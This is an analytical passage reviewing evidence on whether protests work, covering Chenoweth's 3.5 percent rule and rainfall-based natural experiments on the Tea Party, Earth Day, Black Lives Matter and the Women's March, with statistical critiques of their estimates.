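Campaigns' average peak participation also fell, from about 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent since 2010. Turnout and success fell together, which fits the idea that larger turnout helps campaigns succeed. It doesn't prove it, because governments were changing over the same years.

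Chenoweth's explanation has shifted somewhat. In 2020 they mostly blamed the movements, which had come to rely on mass demonstrations and neglected strikes and civil disobedience. Large demonstrations have become easier to organise at short notice, so they worry governments less. In the 2025 Harvard Magazine interview, Chenoweth gave more weight to the actions of governments, which purge officers of doubtful loyalty, harden their police against sympathy for protesters, and lend each other troops. Chenoweth regards the fall in defections, especially by security forces, as even more significant than the overreliance on demonstrations.

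Most of the successes in the table date from before 2010, when generals were more willing to change sides. If crowds bring down governments partly by prompting such defections, then a campaign that mobilises 3.5 percent of the population is probably less likely to succeed in 2026 than it was in 1989. Too few recent campaigns have reached that threshold to estimate how much less likely.

### Twelve million Americans

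The United States has a little over 340 million people, so 3.5 percent is about 12 million, far more than took part in the largest recent protests.

| No Kings protest | Estimated turnout | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 4–6 million | 1.2–1.8 percent |
| October 2025 | nearly 7 million | 2 percent |
| Third protest, 2026 | 8 million | about 2.3 percent |

Data journalists produced the June 2025 range independently by adding up local crowd estimates from the public, and its width gives a fair idea of how uncertain such counts are. The October 2025 figure is the organisers' own. The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?* gives the 2026 figure as an estimate, which looks more like the organisers' numbers than an independent count. Even on that figure, the movement is about 4 million people short of 3.5 percent and would have to grow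 by half. The gap is wider if the organisers overcount. Froomkin reports that the fourth protest, in October 2026, was quieter than the earlier ones.

It is also unclear whether a No Kings day counts as one event, because the totals add together thousands of gatherings across the country. The Serbs who brought down Milošević went to the capital, where they could surround key buildings. Eight million people spread over thousands of towns show wide support and may worry members of Congress from places that rarely see a protest, but they put far less physical pressure on any one institution.

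The rule uses turnout at a single peak event, not the total over a longer period. According to the estimates Tanner cites, between 15 and 26 million people, or 4.5 to 8 percent of the population, took part in the Black Lives Matter protests over the summer of 2020. But no single day drew anything like the 12 million people needed to reach the threshold. The protesters were also calling for changes to policing, so the threshold may not apply to them at all.

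### Reform campaigns in democracies

Chenoweth and Stephan deliberately left out reform campaigns because their success is harder to judge than the fall of a dictator. A movement for better policing or lower emissions may win half of what it wants, or win it ten years later. Chenoweth has warned that the findings may not apply to movements with goals other than those studied.

The climate group Extinction Rebellion adopted the 3.5 percent figure as part of its strategy. In *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (2020), Kyle Matthews, who was sympathetic to the group and hoped to make its strategy more effective, argued that the data concern the overthrow of mostly autocratic governments and don't apply to change within liberal democracies. An article in *Convergence* describes meetings in which organisers calculated 3.5 percent of a target population to work out how many people they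 needed to win on a particular issue, a use the dataset doesn't support.

The reasons for expecting the threshold to work are also different in a democracy. Under a dictatorship, the critical moment is often when soldiers refuse to shoot protesters, but a democratic government facing a march for a carbon tax has not ordered anyone to shoot. Legislators may change their minds, but mostly because they are worried about the next election, so the views of the 96.5 percent who stayed at home matter more than those of the marchers. Strikes can still cause disruption, but a peaceful Saturday march causes very little.

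In Puerto Rico in 2019, hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated and stopped work until the governor resigned. A crowd of 200,000 would have been about 6 percent of the island's roughly 3.2 million people. This looks like a success for the 3.5 percent rule in a place with free elections, though the protesters wanted one man out, which resembles a maximalist campaign more than a campaign for reform. In Chile in October of that year, a million people, about 5 percent of the population, reportedly joined protests against President Sebastián Piñera's government. Piñera served out his term, and the government entered long negotiations over its fiscal policies. Whether Chile counts as a failure depends on how the protests are coded, since they didn't remove the president but were probably at least a partial success as a campaign against austerity.

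There is no good evidence that a reform campaign will win if it reaches 3.5 percent, and it doesn't have to reach that figure to win. Even revolutions have succeeded with less. In the 1990s, the most successful decade for nonviolent campaigns, average peak participation was below the threshold. Chenoweth has since worked with Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking on how movements can win with small numbers by concentrating on the government supporters who are most likely to break away. That work is more useful than the threshold to groups campaigning for limits on AI, whose protests are a tiny fraction of 3.5 percent of any country's population.

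Chenoweth's research covers whole campaigns, including boycotts, strikes and other refusals to cooperate as well as demonstrations. In an interview on PolicyCast, the Harvard Kennedy School's podcast, Chenoweth said there was no evidence that nonviolent protests succeed on their own.

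## Did the 2009 Tea Party rallies change votes?

The Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009 probably won the Republican Party extra votes in the 2010 midterm elections, but the number is uncertain by more than a factor of five. Madestam and colleagues put it at about 12 votes per protester, one of the best-known estimates in research on protest. Chenoweth studied campaigns that lasted months or years, but this study measures the effects of a single day by comparing places where it rained with places where it stayed dry.

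### A movement's first big day

The Tea Party was a loose conservative and libertarian movement that grew out of anger at the government's response to the 2008 financial crisis. In February 2009 Rick Santelli, an editor at the business channel CNBC, went on air to attack a plan to refinance mortgages and called for a "Chicago Tea Party". A few small protests followed. Local groups then organized a national day of rallies on 15 April, the deadline for filing federal tax returns, with events in 542 counties.

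The tax calendar set the date of the rallies, so organisers couldn't choose a day with good weather. The movement also had one broad aim, to move policy to the right, which makes its success easier to measure than that of a movement with many demands.

Nobody made an official count of the crowds. Madestam and colleagues collected estimates from the Tea Party itself, the New York Times and a think tank in Kansas City that monitors the far right. Averaging the three sources for each county gives about 440,000 protesters nationwide, and taking the highest gives about 810,000. In the Harvard Crimson article *Political Protests Change Behavior, Says Study*, Le mistakes these two estimates of the same crowds for growth in attendance.

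The researchers used records from about 12,000 weather stations and counted a county as rainy if it got at least 0.1 inches of rain on the day of the rallies. Of the 2,758 counties in the sample, 588 were rainy.

Places that often get April rain may also vote differently from places that rarely do. The rainy counties had a 25 percent chance of rain on a typical April day, compared with 20 percent for the dry ones. The researchers therefore worked out each county's usual chance of rain from April days between 1980 and 2008, divided the counties into ten equal groups by that chance, and adjusted for group. They also adjusted for region, population, income, unemployment, race, immigration and votes in earlier elections.

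If the comparison is fair, rain in April 2009 should not predict votes cast in November 2008, and it doesn't. After most of the same adjustments, the Republican vote in 2008 was slightly higher in the counties that later had a wet rally, by 0.46 percent of the population (standard error 0.52), which is well within chance. The 2010 difference is in the opposite direction, so existing Republican weakness in the rainy counties can't easily explain it.

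### Twelve votes per protester

Rain cut attendance by 0.082 percent of a county's population (standard error 0.021), about half the average attendance of 0.16 percent.

In November 2010 the Republicans received fewer votes where the rally had been wet. The shortfall was 1.04 percent of the population, with a standard error of 0.30, or about 7 percent of the usual Republican vote. If rain affected the election only by keeping protesters at home, dividing one effect by the other gives the votes per protester:

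1.04 ÷ 0.082 = 12.7

In a county of 100,000 people, rain kept about 82 people away from the rally, and the Republicans received about 1,040 fewer votes a year and a half later. That is about 12.7 votes for each person kept away. The published figure is 12.59, and the small difference comes from rounding.

The estimate of 12.59 extra votes per protester has a standard error of 4.21, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 21. Even the low end is well above one vote per protester, so the protesters themselves can't have cast all the extra votes.

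The answer also depends heavily on the crowd counts. Using the highest count for each county instead of the average about doubles the estimated share of the population that rain kept away, to 0.170 percent, which roughly halves the estimated votes per protester.

The paper's drafts show how much these choices matter. In December 2011 Madestam and colleagues reported 15 votes per protester, or 7 on their most conservative estimate. A year later, they circulated a draft with all four estimates below. Standard errors are in brackets.

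| How the draft measures protesters and votes | Average of the crowd counts | Highest crowd count |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people in each county | 14.20 (4.77) | 7.19 (2.56) |
| Share of each county's population | 12.59 (4.21) | 6.10 (2.22) |

The published article gives 12.59 in its main text and the other three in an appendix. A careful summary would be "about 6 to 14, before allowing for chance".

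### The national total

The article also estimates that the rallies added between 3.2 and 5.8 million Republican votes nationwide. A footnote says the authors multiplied the number of protesters by 12.59, but that would give between 5.5 and 10.2 million. The published range matches the 7.19 in the 2012 draft:

440,000 × 7.19 = 3.2 million

810,000 × 7.19 = 5.8 million

The authors state in the draft that they used the conservative estimate. They seem to have kept the totals and changed the footnote when they revised the paper.

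The lower total also has a second problem, because it multiplies 7.19, an estimate based on the highest crowd counts, by the low count of 440,000. The 7.19 should be multiplied by 810,000 instead. Multiplying each of the four estimates in the table by the crowd count it came from gives a total between 4.9 and 6.2 million. Uncertainty about crowd size therefore affects the national total much less than the published range suggests.

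A total of 5 or 6 million votes is hard to believe. In the draft, the average county cast about 14,900 Republican votes and 12,700 Democratic ones, or roughly 41 million and 35 million across the sample. Republicans led by about 6 million, so the estimate implies that the parties would have roughly tied without one afternoon of rallies. But Republicans would surely have gained votes anyway, because they were running against a new president's party while unemployment was above 9 percent in much of the country.

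Madestam and colleagues call the total a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn that the low end of the statistical range is much smaller, a little under 2 million by my arithmetic. They also list possible sources of error other than chance, including spillovers between counties. The calculation also extrapolates from a comparison of larger and smaller rallies to what would have happened with no rallies at all.

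### What else changed where it stayed dry

By July 2010, before the election, dry counties had about 13 percent more local Tea Party organisers, measured by profiles on the websites of the five main national groups. Most people with these profiles led local chapters.

Attendance at later rallies changed much more. When the movement rallied again on 15 April 2010, turnout was higher by 0.065 percent of the population in counties where it had been dry on the day of the 2009 rallies. Average turnout in 2010 was 0.070 percent, so good weather in 2009 roughly doubled the size of the next year's rally. For every 100 extra protesters in 2009, about 79 more turned out in 2010, though we can't tell from the data whether they were the same people.

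Residents of counties that stayed dry on the day of the rallies also gave about 14 percent more to the political action committee of the Tea Party Express, a national group. The increase was only about $1.70 for each extra protester. The article's text describes it as $1.70 per resident for each extra percentage point of the population protesting, which is 100 times too high. These figures cover only one committee, and donors may also have given to others.

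Newspapers in areas where it rained on the day of the rallies ran about one fewer article on the Tea Party that week, a drop of 20 to 25 percent. The gap then mostly closed, but it reopened around a few key dates, such as the 2010 rallies. Extra local coverage may have helped the movement on those dates, but it was not continuous.

For opinion, the researchers used a national survey of about 1,140 people from October 2010, weeks before the election. Rain at the 2009 rally is linked to differences in every answer they examined:

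| Answer in October 2010 | Average | Increase where the rally was dry |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly supports the Tea Party | 12 percent | 5.7 points |
| Has a favourable view of Sarah Palin | 31 percent | 5.7 points |
| Feels outraged about how things are going | 17 percent | 4.6 points |
| Opposes higher taxes on incomes above $250,000 | 23 percent | 5.8 points |
| Thinks Americans have less freedom than in 2008 | 44 percent | 6.5 points |
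| Has an unfavourable view of President Obama | 24.5 percent | 4.6 points |

The standard errors are between 2 and 3 points, so each of these effects could be close to zero or around 10 points.

Members of the House of Representatives also seem to have responded. The American Conservative Union, a campaign group, scores each member from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way on a list of bills. In 2009, members from dry districts scored 1.9 to 2.8 points higher than members from rainy ones, depending on whether the researchers included members who missed some of the votes. In 2010 the gap was 3.2 to 4.3 points. That year's list had 24 votes, each worth about 4.2 points, so the effect was about one extra conservative vote per member. The average Democrat and Republican were about 85 points apart. Many of the bills would have passed or failed regardless.

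Finally, Democratic members were 9.4 percentage points more likely to choose not to run again if their district's rally had dry weather, and there was no such effect for Republicans. I wouldn't take the size of this estimate literally. It is twice the overall retirement rate for Democratic members, which was 4.7 percent, or about 12 of 256. A few personal decisions could have produced it.

### Changed minds or higher turnout?

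The abstract of the article attributes the effects to changed political views, but its figures for votes point mainly to turnout.

If the rallies had converted many Democratic voters, the Democrats should have lost votes in the dry counties. Instead, their vote there was higher by 0.14 percent of the population, with a standard error of 0.35, so the difference could easily be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval includes a Democratic loss of up to about 0.56 percent of the population, roughly half of the Republican gain. So some people may have switched parties, but they were probably a minority of the extra Republican voters.

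The Republican share of the vote was also 1.55 points higher in counties that stayed dry on the day of the rallies. Extra turnout could explain nearly all of this gap without any voters switching parties, because adding 1.04 percent of the population to the Republican vote and 0.14 percent to the Democratic vote raises the Republican share by about 1.5 points.

The survey seems to support the other view, since people in dry districts expressed more conservative opinions than people in rainy ones. But its effects look too big. Rain kept less than a tenth of one percent of the population away from the rallies, while strong support for the Tea Party fell by 5.7 percentage points among those surveyed. At face value, that is about 70 strong supporters lost for each missing protester. This calculation is only a rough guide, and the researchers don't make it because they have no attendance figures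 for districts.

Survey respondents in dry districts put their chance of voting 6.7 points higher than those in rainy districts, but the extra votes cast for both parties came to about 1.2 percent of the population, or less than 2 percent of adults. The survey effect is about four times as large. Some respondents may have said they would vote and then stayed at home, or a small sample may have exaggerated the difference by chance. Either way, the survey's opinion results deserve less weight than the vote counts.

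Turnout and persuasion can also overlap. Someone who already leaned Republican might become angrier about taxes, tell a pollster so, and vote in a midterm they would otherwise have skipped. Their views would have changed even though they had not switched parties.

### How a rally could bring in people who weren't there

Madestam and colleagues think most of the extra votes came indirectly, because a good first rally started a stronger local movement, which then spent eighteen months recruiting, raising money and getting people to the polls.

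Interviews support this. Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson interviewed activists for a 2011 book on the Tea Party and found that most first became involved at the April 2009 rallies. Many local groups were started by organisers who first met at a rally or similar event. In counties where it rained, some of these first meetings presumably never happened.

If 100 more people attend because the sky is clear, the estimates imply that the county ends up with about 9 more organisers and 79 more people at the next year's rally. If they and their friends spend the autumn of 2010 calling neighbours, a few hundred extra votes seem quite possible, but the vote estimate implies about 1,260.

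The estimated number of extra Republican votes may be too high. A 13 percent increase in organisers could raise the Republican total by 7 percent only if the Tea Party were responsible for more than half of all Republican votes, assuming the votes it won rose in proportion to its organisers. The doubling of the 2010 rallies makes the result easier to explain, because it suggests that activity grew by much more than the number of online profiles. Even so, I suspect the true effect is nearer the bottom of the range than the middle.

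The paper also considers a simpler explanation, that politicians judge what voters want by the size of a crowd, and rejects it for two reasons. First, politicians know when it has rained and can allow for it, so a small crowd on a wet day shouldn't mislead them for long. Second, if a wet rally did hide voters' real opinions, polls and later protests would gradually reveal them, so the gap between members from wet and dry districts should shrink. The gap was slightly larger in 2010 than in 2009, but the standard errors are between 0.9 and 1.4 points, so the two years' gaps are not clearly different, which weakens the second argument.

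Habit is another possibility, since people who protest once may become more committed and turn up again. That fits the larger rallies in 2010, but it can't explain votes from people who never attended. The researchers can't separate the remaining explanations with their data. Stan Veuger, a co-author, told Le that personal conversations and the information handed out at rallies might both have contributed.

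The paper also suggests that people who stay home when it rains may be relatively moderate, and that moderates might influence more of their neighbours than activists do. If so, the estimate of 12.59 overstates the average protester's effect.

All of this depends on the rallies being the start of a movement. David Yanagizawa-Drott, another co-author, told Le that similar mechanisms could apply to movements on the left. That is plausible for a new movement whose supporters haven't met, but an established group holding its twentieth march has much less to gain from introducing its supporters to one another.

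### Gelman's doubts

In his blog post *When do protests affect policy?*, the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman calls the study clever and serious but says he is suspicious of any analysis that uses rainfall in this way.

Gelman's main objection is that a single weather front can bring rain to hundreds of neighbouring counties, which also tend to resemble each other politically. If voters in that part of the country were moving away from the Republicans for some unrelated reason, the study would wrongly attribute the shift to the rain. He thinks the data are "more of an N=5 or N=10 thing than N=2758", meaning that they contain only five or ten independent pieces of evidence. He also thinks that adjusting for a county's usual chance of rain may not be enough, because the results could depend on how the researchers do it.

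Madestam and colleagues anticipated part of this. Their standard errors allow counties in the same state to move together in any way, which leaves at most about 50 independent pieces of evidence from the 2,758 counties. If the real number were 10, the standard errors would be roughly 2.2 times as large. The estimated effect of rain on Republican votes would still be 1.04, but its standard error would be about 0.66, and chance could explain it.

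Commenters on Gelman's post disagreed about how many independent experiments the rainfall provided. One estimated from the paper's rainfall map that patches of similar weather were up to 1,000 miles across, which would mean about four independent experiments nationwide. When a second reader challenged him, he accepted that there might be as many as 48. The second reader argued that April rain can be very local, citing weather records from Alabama, Florida and Georgia in which the correlation between wet days at stations less than 50 kilometres apart was only 0.62. Near the edge of a front, a researcher can compare a wet county with a dry one nearby.

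The article reports two further checks that bear on the objection. First, the researchers allowed for links between counties up to about 1,400 miles apart, including across state borders, and the standard errors were broadly similar. They also paired each rainy county with the four most similar dry ones and found effects at least as large. Gelman had said he would put more trust in an analysis that matched places on their earlier characteristics, but matching doesn't increase the number of independent storms, so it addresses only part of his complaint. The researchers also ran placebo tests with rain on other April days.

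The results for attendance and for the number of Republican votes held up best. When the researchers measured rain within 10 miles of the centre of each area, the county results barely changed, but the effects on political beliefs and on House members' votes in 2009 shrank and were no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the Republican share of the vote weakened when they left out some of their adjustments. The 2012 draft drops an earlier finding about protests at town-hall meetings on health care, because that finding depended on how they measured rain.

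Rain may also have affected the election in ways other than through attendance, which would violate the exclusion restriction. The paper raises two possibilities. A wet rally is less fun, so attendees may go home less inspired, and journalists may be less willing to cover it. In either case, the lost votes would come from a worse rally, so they would still be evidence that the rallies mattered. But dividing them by the number of missing protesters would overstate each protester's effect.

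Gelman agrees with the study that protests work mostly by getting potential supporters more involved in politics, and he thinks they often antagonise the average voter. This fits a Republican gain that came mainly from turnout. He adds that it may not matter much how seriously people take the study's exact numbers. They do matter to a group choosing between spending its money on a rally or on knocking on doors, because 12 votes per protester might justify the rally and 2 might not.

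## Is rainfall a sound way to measure what protests do?

Rainfall can be a sound way to measure what a protest did, but few studies meet the three conditions this requires. The rain must have kept people at home, must not have changed the outcome in any other way, and must not have happened to fall on places that were already changing. Of the four weather studies compared here, only the Tea Party study offers reasonable evidence on all three, and even there the size of the effect is very uncertain.

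Since 2013, researchers have also used weather to study Earth Day in 1970, the Women's March of 2017, the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and the riots of April 1968, so Gelman's doubts about the Tea Party estimate apply to these studies too.

### 194 other things that rain might change

Researchers usually defend the exclusion restriction by arguing that rain could plausibly have affected votes only through protest. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon 2025) examines this more systematically. It reviews 289 studies and lists 194 variables already linked to weather, each of which might be another way for rain to affect votes.

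One argument against the method is that researchers have used weather to predict different kinds of behaviour, including who goes to the cinema, who votes and who marches. If weather changes all of these, rain could affect the outcome in any one study through the behaviours measured in the others.

The 194 routes are only possibilities, and the count depends on how thoroughly someone searches. *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog, discusses an early draft that listed 137. A route matters only if rain on the day of the protest changed the variable, and the variable then changed the outcome by a meaningful amount. Mellon therefore also ran a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong another route would have to be to overturn a published result. Routes of plausible strength could often overturn the result.

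The same idea is fairly reassuring when applied to the Tea Party. Counties where it rained on the day of the April 2009 rallies cast fewer Republican votes in 2010, by 1.04 percent of their population (standard error 0.30). If rain had reduced the Republican vote by 0.45 percent of the population through some route other than the rallies, the remaining 0.59 would be just under two standard errors, and chance could explain it. In a county of 100,000 people, that would mean a wet day in April 2009 stopped about 450 people from voting Republican in November 2010 for some reason unconnected with the rally, and it is hard to think of one.

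### What one wet day can do

Many of the known effects of weather take a season or longer. A drought ruins a harvest, and a rainy region has a different economy from a dry one. A study that compared wet places with dry places would mix these effects with those of protest. The later protest studies, like the Tea Party one, avoid this by looking at particular dates and adjusting for each place's normal weather. I find this mostly convincing, because one day's rain does little to a harvest, and people forget small disruptions, such as a missed trip to the cinema, by the next election.

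Wet days come in runs, so a county that was wet on the day of a rally was probably wetter than usual that week. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) handled this in *Every Day Is Earth Day* by analysing rain on Earth Day, 22 April 1970, together with rain on the other days of that month. If wet spells explained the results, rain on the 21st or the 23rd should matter about as much as rain on the 22nd, and in general it didn't.

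Some routes exist only on the day of the protest, such as reporters staying indoors. No adjustment for normal weather can remove those.

### One storm covers hundreds of counties

Gelman's main objection was that one storm can cover hundreds of neighbouring counties, whose politics also tend to shift together. This can make a result look more certain than it is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has ten regions of 200 counties each. On the day of a protest, it rains across five regions and stays dry in the other five. The protest has no effect, but over the next year each region's vote shifts for reasons specific to that region, typically by 2 percentage points in either direction, and all the counties in a region shift together.

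The gap between the wet and dry regions will still typically be about 1.3 points, because there are only ten independent shifts to average. An analyst who treats the 2,000 counties as separate experiments will calculate a standard error of about 0.09 points. The 1.3-point gap will then appear to be about 14 standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance.

The usual standard error is misleading only when both rain and vote shifts follow regional patterns. If rain covered whole regions but votes shifted independently from one county to the next, the standard error would be about right. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015), a working paper by Jo Thori Lind, shows this in theory and in simulations. When outcomes also followed regional trends, standard tests found a nonexistent effect in up to 99 percent of cases. Lind found the same problem in Norwegian data, where rain on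 days without an election appeared to affect turnout.

The usual remedy is to allow for correlation between nearby counties, as the Tea Party study did, but this works only if the area is big enough, and storms cross state borders. Another approach uses historical weather records. *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall’s Effect on Turnout* summarises an article that treats 73 years of past rain as draws from the same random process that produced the rain on an election day. The article reanalyses an influential study of turnout in American presidential elections and concludes that conventional methods may understate the uncertainty.

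### Moving the protest to another date

A placebo test applies the same idea to a protest. The researcher pretends that the rally took place on some other date, takes the rain that fell that day, and repeats the whole analysis. After doing this for hundreds of dates, the researcher counts how many give an effect at least as large as the real one. That share is the placebo p-value. (An ordinary p-value is the chance of seeing an effect this large if the true effect is zero. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is below 0.05.)

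The rainfall on the fake dates comes from real storms, so its shape and size are realistic. If the ordinary standard errors are too small, or if rain affects votes whatever the day, many of the fake dates will also produce large effects. The test can't detect an effect of rain on votes that bypasses the protest but occurs only on the day of the protest.

Madestam and colleagues ran placebo tests using 627 other April days, leaving out days when very few counties had rain. None of the dates between 1980 and 2008 had a cumulative effect as large as that of 15 April 2009. Michael Dickens, who reviewed these studies on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, notes that the placebo p-values were a little higher than the ordinary ones, so the original standard errors were probably slightly too small.

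This answers much of Gelman's complaint that the country had only five or ten independent patches of weather that day, because the fake dates also had only a few big patches each and the real date still stood out. The 627 dates are not fully independent, since one wet spell can cover several of them, but they come from many different years.

### Earth Day, 1970

Senator Gaylord Nelson conceived Earth Day as a one-off event to force the environment into national politics. Between 20 and 25 million people, about one in ten Americans, took part on 22 April 1970, and the day wasn't widely observed again until 1990. The 20-year gap makes it a good subject for this method, because the effect of the first Earth Day isn't mixed with the effects of annual repeats.

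Hungerman and Moorthy used a national survey that asked people between 1977 and 1993 whether the country spent too little on the environment. Among those who had been under 20 on Earth Day, 74 percent said yes. By my conversion of the published figures, that share was about 2.9 points lower (standard error 1.1) for each extra 4 millimetres of rain (one standard deviation) on Earth Day where they lived. Across all ages there was no clear effect.

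They repeated the analysis with about 500 other April dates:

| Outcome | Ordinary p-value | Placebo p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Wants more environmental spending, under 20 in 1970 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Wants more environmental spending, all ages | 0.584 | 0.358 |
| Carbon monoxide in the air, 1970–88 | 0.162 | 0.080 |
| Babies born with congenital abnormalities, 1980–88 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

The two columns mostly agree, which suggests the standard errors are about right. Dickens considers this the clearest demonstration that the rain method works.

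I am less sure. The most surprising result is on birth defects. By my calculation, an extra 4 millimetres of rain on one day in 1970 goes with about 0.15 percentage points more babies born with an abnormality in the 1980s, against an average of about 1 percent, or roughly one extra case for every seven. For protest to explain this, the rain would have had to shrink the events, weaken people's concern for the environment as a result, and so leave the local air or water dirtier for a decade or more. The evidence for dirtier air is much weaker than the evidence for birth defects. Hungerman and Moorthy found no robust effect on birth weight. They also found no effect on other air pollutants, as they had expected, because those travel long distances.

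They also ran a useful check on birth defects in 1969, the year before the first Earth Day. Rain on Earth Day shouldn't predict those, and it didn't (p = 0.615). But about six of the 503 fake dates did at least as well as the real one, and the researchers tested several outcomes, which raises the odds that one would look impressive by luck.

The result on attitudes is more believable, but part of it is puzzling. The survey recorded where people lived when they answered, and some had moved from another state since they were 16. In the under-20 group, the estimate for these people was nearly as large as the estimate for people who had never moved, even though most of them had presumably spent Earth Day somewhere else. Hungerman and Moorthy suggest that communities with a successful Earth Day changed the people who moved in later, or attracted like-minded ones. Another possible explanation is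 that the wet and dry places differed in some way unrelated to Earth Day. The estimate for people from other states is too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

There is also little evidence that rain kept people away. Nobody counted attendance county by county, so Hungerman and Moorthy used a 1973 survey of 1,308 young adults, of whom only 48 said they had joined a demonstration in 1970. Most versions of their analysis show lower participation where it rained, but the simplest shows no difference. Without a reliable estimate of how much rain reduced attendance, nobody can calculate an effect per participant.

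Much of Earth Day also consisted of school lessons, litter-picking and tree planting. If the result is right, it is better evidence of how a national day of environmental education affects children than of what marches do.

### Black Lives Matter, 2020

Klein Teeselink and Melios, in *Weather to protest*, used rain to estimate how the protests after George Floyd's death affected the 2020 presidential election. In the latest version, each additional 1 percent of a county's population that protested raised the Democratic vote share by 3.3 percentage points (standard error 0.6). An older review gives 5.6 points, probably from an earlier draft.

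The paper accounts for the dependence between counties by letting the change in one county's vote depend on the changes in the counties around it. Klein Teeselink and Melios reported in a 2022 draft that conventional estimates overstated the effect about threefold, and without the adjustment the latest estimate would be 11.9 points instead of 3.3. The smaller estimate may not be the better one. The adjustment is right to remove changes that neighbouring counties share because they had the same storms and political trends, but if a protest in one county changed minds in the next, it also removes part of what the protest achieved.

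The placebo test is a bigger problem. Klein Teeselink and Melios repeated their analysis using rain in nine other periods, and six produced statistically significant effects, when chance alone should produce fewer than one on average at the usual 5% threshold. Rain in the fortnight of 29 April had nearly as large an effect as rain in the period beginning 25 May, although the protests over Floyd's death had not yet begun.

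Their explanation is that wet weather persists. A place with a wet June often had a wet April, so the April rain may just be a proxy for the rain that fell on the protesters. That is possible, but the data would look the same if the rainy parts of the country were moving away from the Democrats for other reasons. Including rain from both periods in one analysis, as Hungerman and Moorthy did with the days of April 1970, would help to tell these explanations apart. Dickens excluded the study from his main average for this reason, and I think he was right.

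The problem probably comes from the protests as much as from the analysis. The Tea Party rallies took place on one afternoon that organisers had fixed in advance, whereas the Black Lives Matter protests went on for weeks. Rain over several weeks depends more on region and season than rain on a single day does, so it is much less random.

The published paper also has a difference-in-differences analysis that doesn't use weather, so the failed placebo test doesn't affect it. By that estimate, the Democratic share rose by 1.2 to 1.8 points more in counties with protests than in similar counties without them, according to King's College London, where Klein Teeselink works. The analysis relies on the Democratic share having followed the same trend in both groups beforehand, which is a lot to assume of counties that differed as much as these did.

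Engist and Schafmeister (2022), in *Do political protests mobilize voters*, found no effect on voter registration in 2,136 counties across 32 states, whether or not the local protests involved violence. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Klein Teeselink and Melios, who think the protests mainly changed people's preferences rather than just mobilising existing Democrats. Engist and Schafmeister suggest that the protests were so large, and so prominent in the news, that having one nearby made little difference. If so, comparisons between counties will miss most of the movement's effect.

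### The Women's March, 2017

About three million people joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017, the day after President Trump's first inauguration. In *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, Larreboure and González (2021) first tried the Tea Party design, which depends on rain reducing attendance. But marches in rainy counties were, if anything, slightly larger, by 0.19 percent of the population (standard error 0.29), so rain could not be used to estimate the effect of attendance.

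Larreboure and González used an algorithm to select the best predictor of attendance from 50 measures of the weather that day, and it selected temperature compared with the January norm. Where the day was warmer by one standard deviation of this measure, the share of the population that marched was 0.43 percentage points lower, against an average of 1 percent. They suggest that people find other things to do outdoors on a mild winter day. That may be true, but it would have been even easier to explain the opposite result, that cold kept people at home.

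In fairness, the algorithm searched for something that predicted attendance, not for something that gave a good result on votes, and the link to attendance is fairly strong by the usual statistical standard.

Their main estimate is that an extra 1 percent of the population marching raised the vote share of women and ethnic-minority candidates in the 2018 House elections by 12.95 percentage points (standard error 5.63). Dickens noticed that a table in the same version of the paper gives 12.70. Women gained about 10 points, which was most of the increase. Women in both parties gained, but the Democrats' overall share did not change.

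A gain of 10 points is too big to be true of the country as a whole. In an earlier draft, Larreboure and González report that women candidates' vote share in the average county rose 7.6 points, from 20.3 percent in 2016 to 27.9 percent in 2018. Since 1 percent of the average county's population marched, the estimate implies that women's share would have fallen without the march. I think the estimate is probably too high, though perhaps the effect was smaller for typical marchers than for those whom the temperature kept away.

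The placebo evidence is thin. The March 2021 draft repeats the analysis with the temperature on 21 January in each of the six previous years. For the vote shares of women and minority candidates, 2017, the year of the march, clearly has the largest estimated effect. For turnout, the 2016 temperature has a larger estimated effect than the 2017 temperature, in the opposite direction. Three of the 24 placebo estimates are more than two standard errors from zero, when about one would be expected by chance. Six placebo years are also far too few, because 2017 would have the largest estimate of the seven about one time in seven even if the march had no effect.

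Temperature also follows broad regional patterns. The same draft lists the counties that had marches and the most extreme temperatures. Of the 22 unusually warm counties, 14 are in Illinois, Indiana, Michigan and Ohio, and of the 21 unusually cool ones, 13 are in California, so the study is partly comparing the Great Lakes with California. The estimated effect gets larger when California is left out. But the extra checks on the standard errors allow for correlation only between counties within 50 or 100 kilometres of each other, and a mass of warm air is far wider than that. The 50-kilometre check raises the standard error on the 12.95 estimate to 8.36, which gives a 95 percent range of about −4 to 30.

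The results also all lost statistical significance when Larreboure and González replaced the adjustments chosen by the algorithm with those from the Tea Party study and a few related to women, though the estimates stayed about as large or grew.

To their credit, they tested the exclusion restriction more thoroughly than most. They gathered almost 8,000 newspaper articles about the march and found no relationship between temperature and the amount of coverage. They also worked out how strong another route from temperature to votes would have to be to overturn their results. For the main outcomes it would need to be about half as strong as the measured effect. (The paper gives 18 percent for women's vote share, but its own figures, 2.6 divided by 4.96, make 52 percent.)

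Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation* compares places by their distance from the marches instead of using weather. More conservative women ran in Republican primaries near the marches, but this did not lead to wins. Democratic women ran and won in greater numbers regardless of how close they were to a march. This doesn't refute the weather study, because vote share and victories are different outcomes, but it gives little support to the idea that a large local march got women elected.

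### What the studies add up to

Dickens averaged the results of the natural experiments. He discloses that he donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work. He publishes his code and lists the changes he made to his methods.

His main figure is 11.95, with a standard error of 4.00 (p = 0.003). It comes from only two studies:

| Protest | Vote share per protester | Standard error |
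|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | 18.81 | 7.85 |
| Women's March, 2017 | 9.62 | 4.47 |
| Average | 11.95 | 4.00 |

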